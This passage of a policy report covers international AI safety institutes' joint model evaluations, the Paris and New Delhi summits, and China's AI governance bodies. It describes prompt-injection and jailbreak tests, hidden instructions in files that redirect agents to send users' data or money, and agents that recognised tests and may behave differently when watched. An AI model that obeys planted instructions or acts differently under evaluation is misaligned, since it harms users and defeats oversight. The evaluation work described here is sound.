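France's institute, INESIA, coordinates public bodies that already existed. Australia worked in a similar way before it had an institute. Its industry department attended the Network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, while four outside organisations supplied the technical work: the national science agency's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales' AI Institute (Australian Department of Industry). A coordinating office can bring in specialists quickly, but its delegate may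 never have run an evaluation and may have to consult several bodies before agreeing to anything.

### First joint test: three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model was open, so they could run it without asking Meta. They wanted to compare their own testing methods, so they chose public question sets that were already too easy for leading models.

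On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore first recorded 89.9% correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their programs picked out the final answer and how long an answer they allowed. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

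A second dataset, SQuAD 2.0, checks whether a model invents answers to questions that a passage does not answer. Here the institutes tested the same model but deliberately used different prompts. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American team, which spent more time refining its prompt and let the model reason before answering, scored 82.7, while Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The scores differed because of these test conditions, not because any institute made a mistake.

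Differences of this size matter for the thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul, because a shared threshold is of little use until testers agree on how to measure a model against it. If a company set its limit at a score of 80 on some dangerous task, for example, a model could be over the limit by the American method but below it by the British and Singaporean methods.

The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, for which developers have less training text.

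### Second joint test: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards still work when a user switches language. They published a summary on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. The Network's members translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 translations, and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on the translations and the originals. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

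Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia reran the Mandarin test and Japan reran the Japanese one, to see whether a different computing set-up would change the results. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language graded it too.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that human graders accepted 85.1% of answers from one model and 73.7% from the other. Most other languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

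The automatic grader was a bigger problem than the gap between languages. Its verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, it accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, it passed an answer, which the human reviewer failed, that told a user how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair and advised consulting a lawyer.

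Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired. A prompt meant to get the model to infringe copyright was therefore a request for something legal.

These results are rough because they come mostly from a single run and few people checked each language. The published report also does not list scores by model name, so a buyer or regulator cannot use it to choose between models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, cited the Singapore-led testing in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English.

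A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking. Britain ran Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and a set that France had built for internal use. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts before starting, so they needed much less checking than in November (Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025)).

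### Third joint test: agents

In July 2025 the Network published its largest exercise, on AI agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. The United States, which had helped lead the first test and contributed analysis to the second, did not take part.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information that tested two agents on 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money elsewhere. Tasks in a third group were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

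One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that even the best results were lower than those for the worst category in the previous exercise. The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail without doing any harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such failures.

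A few agents also noticed that the test was not real. One invented personal details and filled in an application for an American social security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It might have behaved differently with a real application.

Automatic graders did worse than before. The two grading models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient for most languages. In one task an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classed the request as harmless. South Korea tried the tasks on several other models and found that larger ones usually passed more often, with one exception the researchers could not explain.

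Britain led the second strand, on hacking. British, Australian and EU staff ran two open models on two sets of challenges, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warned, however, that a limit that suited these models could be too low for better ones. Making output more random worsened one model's results but hardly affected the other's. Faults in the test computers occurred in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate their ability.

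In the three exercises, the institutes learned more about their tests than about the models. They found that two competent governments can get different scores when they test the same model, and they identified several of the reasons. They did not report in any of the exercises whether a new frontier model was safe to release.

### Three changes of name

The United States' priorities changed soon after it hosted the San Francisco meeting. The Network had no settled chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July 2025, according to slides by Korea AISI. The American institute still attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver that July. Kenya was the only member missing from the published list of attendees.

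Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models.

The American renaming in June came with more hostility to the old name. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in a statement quoted by CIO Dive. He wanted the renamed body to be industry's main contact in government for testing. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a deliberate turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, drew the opposite conclusion and welcomed "the continuation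 of the Institute's core mission".

Both were partly right. CAISI kept testing unreleased models and signed up more companies than the old institute had, but its work has become harder for outsiders to see. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. By then it had its third name, which includes "super intelligence", a term some experts consider "more aspirational than accurate" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

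The Network also changed its name in December 2025, at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego, replacing "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became the Network's coordinator, responsible for helping to shape the members' technical work and for leading the writing of shared guidance in 2026. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

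The members left San Diego without agreeing on whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, or on how strictly to standardise reports (AI Security Institute).

### The first best-practice document

In July 2026 the Network met with industry leaders and civil society organisations in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference. They compared testing tools and discussed the difficulty of evaluating agents. Members also published papers on questions left over from San Diego. Singapore's institute covered the testing of complete products, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools, and France's covered what to test first when money is short. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except where details could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*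 (2026)).

The meeting coincided with the completion of the Network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and it builds on draft American guidance from NIST. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly of what a model can do.

The members had already agreed that an evaluator should state the purpose of a test. The evaluator should also define precisely what the test measures before choosing the questions. A test cannot distinguish between leading models if they all answer every question correctly, and it will overstate a model's ability if the questions have leaked into that model's training data.

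The most detailed advice concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators often try several prompts and keep the best. If they report its score on the same questions they used to choose it, they will overstate the model's ability. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate groups: a handful for exploring, about 70 to 80% for adjusting the method, and 20 to 30% for the final score.

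The split can leave too few tasks for a precise final score when a test is small. The 2025 exercise had 156 tasks per language, so the split would leave only 31 to 47 for the final score, and a single task would move the result by two or three percentage points. The Network calls the split percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

Much of the remaining advice deals with problems the institutes had met themselves. Evaluators should record their settings, the exact model version and the company hosting it, since the same model can perform differently under another host. They should state whether the model's safeguards were on, repeat each question, and check automatic grading against human grading. They should also read the model's answers, because a model may cheat by finding a solution file or looking up the answers online.

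A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it may recognise one without saying so. Evaluators have no good solution to this problem yet. They can only report any signs of recognition they see and discuss how it might have affected the result.

The guidance has large gaps. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps a person do something dangerous, or tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still not know whether a score was alarming. Nor does it provide the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul in 2024.

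### Was it a retreat from safety?

In 2024 the members said they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "minimize harm", though they also mentioned its benefits. By 2026 they were writing mainly about trust and "confident adoption". They ran all their joint tests of safeguards, fraud and hacking before the network was renamed, and the first guidance issued under the new name leaves out most such testing. One outside account, CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, treated the renaming as a change of mandate.

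The members' explanation is still partly convincing. The three exercises had shown that their measurements were not yet reliable enough to support strong claims about safety, so improving them was a sensible next step. The Network had also concentrated on method from the start. Its pilot test used school mathematics, and it had no joint programme of testing dangerous models to abandon. The other governments also did not follow the American lead at home. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, and Australia chose the word for a new institute after the United States had dropped it.

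The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay. The country has the most frontier laboratories, so its departure would have damaged the Network more than dropping a word from the name. No American staff took part in the largest joint test in 2025, but CAISI hosted the members that December, and two months later NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network.

The United States has stayed in the network, but this has not ensured that it is open about its testing. The members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should publish their methods. In August 2026 the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

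The Network's next guidance will show its priorities more clearly than its name does. Members have said they will give particular attention to agents, and the Paris Call gave the Network a further role in November 2026. If the new guidance covers fraud, leaks and hacking by agents, the Network will return to the dangers the institutes examined together in 2025.

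## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025–2026

The ministers who met in Seoul hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in France. The statement that governments signed in Paris in February 2025 is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and competition between companies, and does not address thresholds. A year later, in New Delhi, 90 states endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

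The number of signatories rose as the agenda widened, and the largest gains were among countries that have no frontier laboratory.

| Summit text | States | African states among them | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 7 | No | No | Yes |
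| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The Paris statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. The copy of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Six countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States.

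The most concrete results were new bodies. Nine countries, including Kenya, Chile, Germany and India, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. A note in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI.

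The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risk they promise to keep working on is AI's threat to the integrity of information. The paragraph does not mention biological weapons or models that evade human oversight, both of which the ministers in Seoul had singled out.

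The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the member states finished voting on the text four days before the Paris summit, after two extensions, and that all were in favour. The Council filed the text as a non-binding instrument ("NBI").

One version of the AI Action Summit statement has a longer list of signatories, which includes no frontier laboratories but adds UN agencies, research institutes, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face.

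### Two refusals

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. The nearest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance told the delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

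Vance's speech does not fully explain the US refusal to sign, because the Paris statement regulates nothing. The statement does, however, support a UN dialogue on AI governance and refer to gender equality and sustainable development, which the Trump administration was unlikely to welcome. Press reports of Washington's dislike for the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity therefore fit the text better than Vance's complaint about regulation.

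On the day Britain did not sign the Paris declaration, Downing Street said that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", and denied that Britain was following the United States (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). Five months later, Baroness Twycross, a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other Paris agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity, but still found the main text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security (Twycross, 2025).

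Both criticisms are accurate, but it is less clear that they justify refusing a harmless text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trading partners than a change of policy. It noted that the government was still promising binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

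### What the companies did in Paris

AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that French organisers wanted the summit to bring investment to Europe's AI industry. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned private spending in France. Companies could join a new coalition for sustainable AI, which Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* described as intended for the sector's leading firms. The summit produced no joint promise on severe risks to follow the one made in Seoul.

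The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were now due, and several appeared at the last moment. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, while xAI released a draft and Google DeepMind revised its existing framework.

A summit deadline therefore had some effect, at least on companies that cared how they would look when it passed. But the governments in Paris did not follow up. Their statement does not record which companies had met the deadline, and it sets no new one.

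Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to treat the risks with more urgency.

### The New Delhi declaration

The next summit was much larger and focused less on severe risks. *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the event by the consultancy The Asia Group, counts more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and half a million visitors over five days in February 2026. The United States and China did not send heads of state, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. The dates clashed with the Lunar New Year in China. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation.

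India organised the agenda around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, access, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared resources and economic growth. The declaration has a paragraph or two on each. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) traces how the summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. Under that heading in the declaration, the signatories agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", but they do not name any dangers.

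Elsewhere they mostly "take note" of what India and its partners had prepared, including a charter on wider access to AI and a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

The New Delhi declaration hardly changed at the summit. A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in small corrections and in its list of endorsing countries, which was still blank. The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, with both the United States and China on the list (Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026)).

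Published totals of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers range from 88 to 92, partly because the list kept growing. An early official copy, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 90 states and the same two organisations. Both lists include Britain, China and the United States, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

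Thirty-nine of the states on the New Delhi list had not signed in Paris. Seven states that signed in Paris are missing from it: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. The African Union Commission, which also signed in Paris, is missing too. Of the 28 states that signed at Bletchley, only Türkiye endorsed neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris statement, which it had found too vague on global governance and too thin on national security. The New Delhi declaration is even vaguer on global governance, which it barely mentions, and has no more on national security.

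The American change is easier to explain. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in his New Delhi speech, as The Asia Group records, and the declaration does not set any up. It omits the Paris text's references to the UN dialogue, human rights law and gender equality, and adds a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty". The United States also got something it wanted on 20 February, when India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce reliance on Chinese supply chains, and the two governments promised each other AI rules that favour growth.

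### What companies promised in New Delhi

The laboratories had strong commercial reasons to attend. OpenAI began a programme for India with the conglomerate Tata Group, and Google DeepMind agreed to work with Indian government agencies on science and education (Axios (2026)). Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Smith and Crampton (2026) announced that Microsoft was on course to invest $50 billion in poorer countries by 2030, although The Asia Group says Microsoft had already committed this money. The largest sums came from two Indian companies, Reliance ($110 billion) and Adani ($100 billion).

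Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced a separate company text on 19 February, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026)). The Asia Group names eleven companies that joined:

- From North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- From India: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

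It introduces them with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete. *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, in Telecom Live, has a shorter list of nine that omits Amazon and Cohere. All seven North American companies had signed in Seoul, but none of the Indian companies had. Neither list includes Mistral AI, xAI or any Chinese company, although Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu were among the original signatories in Seoul.

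The companies promised to develop better measures of how people use AI across the economy and to publish anonymous, aggregated findings by the next summit, which Switzerland is to host in Geneva in 2027. They also promised to improve how they evaluate models in different languages, cultures and local settings.

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
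| What a company publishes | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Aggregated findings on use |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Geneva summit, 2027 |
| Could it stop a model? | Yes, if the company finds that safeguards cannot keep the risk below its threshold | No |

The New Delhi promises are much less demanding than those made in Seoul. Microsoft could meet much of the first New Delhi promise by continuing the regular report it already published on the spread of AI. But the New Delhi promises are easier to check. It will be clear by the Geneva summit whether a company has published usage findings, whereas the central Seoul promise depends on the company's own judgement of whether its safeguards work.

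Usage data also has public value. A labour ministry that wants to know which jobs AI is changing has few good sources, and the companies' usage data is the best of them. But a company that chooses its own categories and totals can still leave out what would embarrass it.

The second promise matters for safety because the Network of national institutes had found, between 2024 and 2025, that some models' safeguards worked less well in languages other than English. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the promise as the first of its kind and credits years of research and campaigning for it. The promise's weakness is that it lets companies choose what they evaluate. A laboratory could test how well its model answers farmers' questions in Telugu without ever testing whether users can get dangerous instructions from it in that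 language.

Companies are expected to report on their progress through existing channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima reporting scheme, which Meta has never used.

### A report to which states send experts

Each government names an expert to a panel that comments on the International AI Safety Report, but governments do not sign a text or promise to do anything. The report reviews the scientific evidence about what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them.

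The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report series, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The UN, the OECD, the European Union and 29 nations each nominated one panel member for the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The panel gave only technical advice, and neither it nor the report endorses any policy.

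Australia's nominee, for example, was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency's Data61. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* also credits several Australian companies and civil society groups as contributors, so a country's involvement can extend beyond its seat on the panel.

Thirty countries backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. They were the 28 that had signed at Bletchley, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 with the support of all of them except the United States, which Bengio confirmed had declined to back it.

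Backing the report has little effect in law or policy. A government can ignore every finding, and China has nominated an expert both times without accepting any limit on its own laboratories. This makes the American withdrawal more telling, because the United States would have given up almost nothing by staying. In the same month it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which also imposes no duties. The obvious difference between the two documents is that the report is about risk. The report found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that methods of managing them were improving but still insufficient.

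The report has also changed less than any other part of the Bletchley programme. Each full edition appeared shortly before a summit, so that leaders could use it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it.

### The dispute over the wider agenda

Governments originally designed the summits to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI (Perrigo, 2026, in TIME). Judged by that purpose, the series went backwards. The companies promised in Seoul to stop work on any model they could not make safe enough, but in New Delhi they promised to publish statistics. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds lapsed without an announcement. Fortune described the week in India as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

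Critics can also argue that heads of government and the chiefs of the main laboratories rarely meet, and that they have less time for dangerous models when they discuss data centres and trade, which trade ministers and investors can discuss elsewhere.

Defenders of the change point to countries such as Nepal and the Gambia, which have no frontier laboratory and cannot order a test or delay a release. At a summit devoted to testing, their ministers would mostly listen to richer governments talk to American companies. A summit on access gives them something to negotiate for. Smith and Crampton report that AI use in richer countries is roughly twice that in poorer ones and that the gap is widening. According to Fortune, many delegates came to New Delhi hoping that middle powers could keep the benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes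 the summit as putting AI's real-world effects at the centre of global governance.

*Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move from "AI safety" as the organising idea to a broader agenda. But it argued that the texts were too weak and that governments had wasted the chance to agree on how to govern the technology.

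The defenders have explained why a summit should cover access, but not why it should stop covering severe risks. Countries without laboratories also face those risks. An AI-assisted cyberattack can target a hospital in Nairobi whether or not Kenya builds models. Researchers from poorer countries did not treat access and severe risks as competing subjects either. At the New Delhi summit, 15 institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere founded a network for safety research suited to developing countries.

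The long list of endorsements is also weaker evidence of success than it looks. The Asia Group credits the non-binding approach with making it easier to join, which is surely correct. But the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all endorse the text without changing anything they do, so it has not settled a disagreement between them.

The critics' usual assumption that a narrower summit would have achieved more is doubtful after January 2025. Vance said in Paris that he would not discuss safety, and a year later his government declined to endorse a scientific review of the risks. A summit confined to severe risks would probably have lost the country where most of the frontier laboratories are based. India kept the United States and the laboratories involved, but gave up asking them about the most dangerous models.

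## China's participation, and the organisation it founded

China signed the main government texts from the AI summits at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The only ones it did not sign were those from Seoul. It has not taken part in the joint tests that national institutes have run since 2024. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with 28 other states to found an AI organisation in Shanghai, and two months later it agreed with the United States to set up a direct channel for AI incidents.

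### Who represents China

Beijing sends different people to different forums, and those who know most about testing models are seldom the ones who can commit the government.

| Setting | Who represents China | Whom they can commit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety summits | Ministries, with a vice-minister of science and technology at Bletchley and Paris | The government, to non-binding texts |
| Contacts with foreign institutes | CnAISDA | At most its own members |
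| Seoul company commitments | Zhipu AI, and later 01.AI and MiniMax | Their own companies |
| WAICO | Wang Yi, the foreign minister | The state, once the treaty is in force |
| Talks with the United States | He Lifeng, a vice-premier who runs trade negotiations | The government, with the leaders' approval |
| Unofficial dialogues | Individual scientists | Themselves |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington as well as Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry represents China on AI governance, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content and data, has much more power at home. It requires security assessments from developers of large language models and uses a registration system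 to decide which AI services can reach the public.

No Chinese agency both specialises in the dangers of frontier models and has authority over the industrial planners, the security services and the army, all of which have a stake in AI. A foreign government that reaches an understanding with one part of the Chinese state therefore cannot assume that the others will act on it.

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a network of institutions that already existed. Its backers include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Asia Society names six of its members:

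- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).
- CCID, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

Several members of CnAISDA test models, but the association itself does not, unlike CAISI. It seems to be on good terms with the leading Chinese laboratories, but Asia Society found little sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI's staff do, or that they can test models in classified conditions.

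An institute that wanted to compare results with China would probably have to work with a member such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The results would be the laboratory's own, without a government agency's backing. The US government has a further difficulty with the Beijing Academy, which its Commerce Department added to the Entity List in March 2025. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to receive certain American technology.

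An institute with a loose structure can still belong to the Network. France's institute, like CnAISDA, coordinates existing bodies, but it operates under two parts of the French government, so its delegates can speak for France. CnAISDA has influential supporters but no comparable mandate to speak for China.

Chinese technical documents cover the dangers that worried ministers in Seoul. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and deals with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, had published a framework for managing frontier risks. American and Chinese testers would have plenty to compare. But according to Asia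 Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at forums that both attended.

### What Chinese companies promised at home

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body, published AI safety commitments that 17 companies signed. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, none of which has signed the Seoul commitments.

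The companies promised to put staff in charge of safety, to test models before release, including by red-teaming, and to protect their data and computing systems. They also promised to be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and to support research on the safety of newer systems such as agents.

Much of this matches the list of best practices in the Seoul text. Seoul's central promise is that a company will set thresholds for severe risks and will not develop or deploy a model that it cannot keep below them. The Chinese text has no equivalent promise and no deadline for publishing a safety framework. The alliance reached important Chinese developers that the Seoul organisers had not, but with a less demanding text. DeepSeek would not be in breach if one of its models had dangerous abilities, as long as it had tested the model and managed the risk in a way it considered adequate.

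### Unofficial dialogues between scientists

Chinese and Western researchers also meet without their governments, in what diplomats call "Track II" talks. Concordia AI counted 12 such dialogues on AI, according to a September 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by Kimmel, a former American diplomat.

One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, have signed its statements on "red lines" alongside Western scientists. Under the Beijing red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers.

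Those lines are more specific than anything the American and Chinese governments have agreed to on AI. But the scientists had an easier task, since none of them had to carry out the promises or justify them to their country's armed forces.

Kimmel tried to measure how much the views of scientists and diplomats differ by polling seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people from Track II or AI safety work. They rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue by how likely the governments were to make progress and how much that progress would reduce serious risks.

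Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined the two scores, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and terrorists or other non-state actors. The exact rankings don't mean much, because they come from only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts. The former officials' pessimism still deserves weight, because they had watched earlier talks fail.

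### WAICO

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) together name eleven of the signatories.

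- Asia: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan.
- Europe: Belarus, Russia and Serbia.
- Latin America: Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela.

Stan lists the six European and Latin American members and adds that ten others are African and twelve Asian. That makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th.

None of the eleven belongs to the Network. If the regional totals are right, Kenya, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are the only Network members that could be among the unnamed signatories. Some of WAICO's members, including Brazil and Indonesia, had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit. Of the eleven, only China has a company that signed the Seoul commitments.

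WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its members agree to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua summarises the agreement in these general terms. Its summary does not describe the organisation's organs, voting rules, members' duties or any role for companies, and it does not mention thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests before release or loss of control.

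WAICO's agreement creates no new duties for Chinese laboratories if its members have promised only to cooperate, but it could matter a great deal if they have promised to regulate their own developers. It would then matter mainly for China, which has most of the leading developers among the known members.

Signing the agreement did not necessarily establish WAICO. A treaty's terms set when it enters into force, and founding agreements commonly require a certain number of signatories to ratify them first. Xinhua described the 29 countries as founding members on the day they signed, but gave no date for the agreement's entry into force.

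Xi presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and made a broader case for the organisation the next day, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

### The US–China talks before September 2026

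American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

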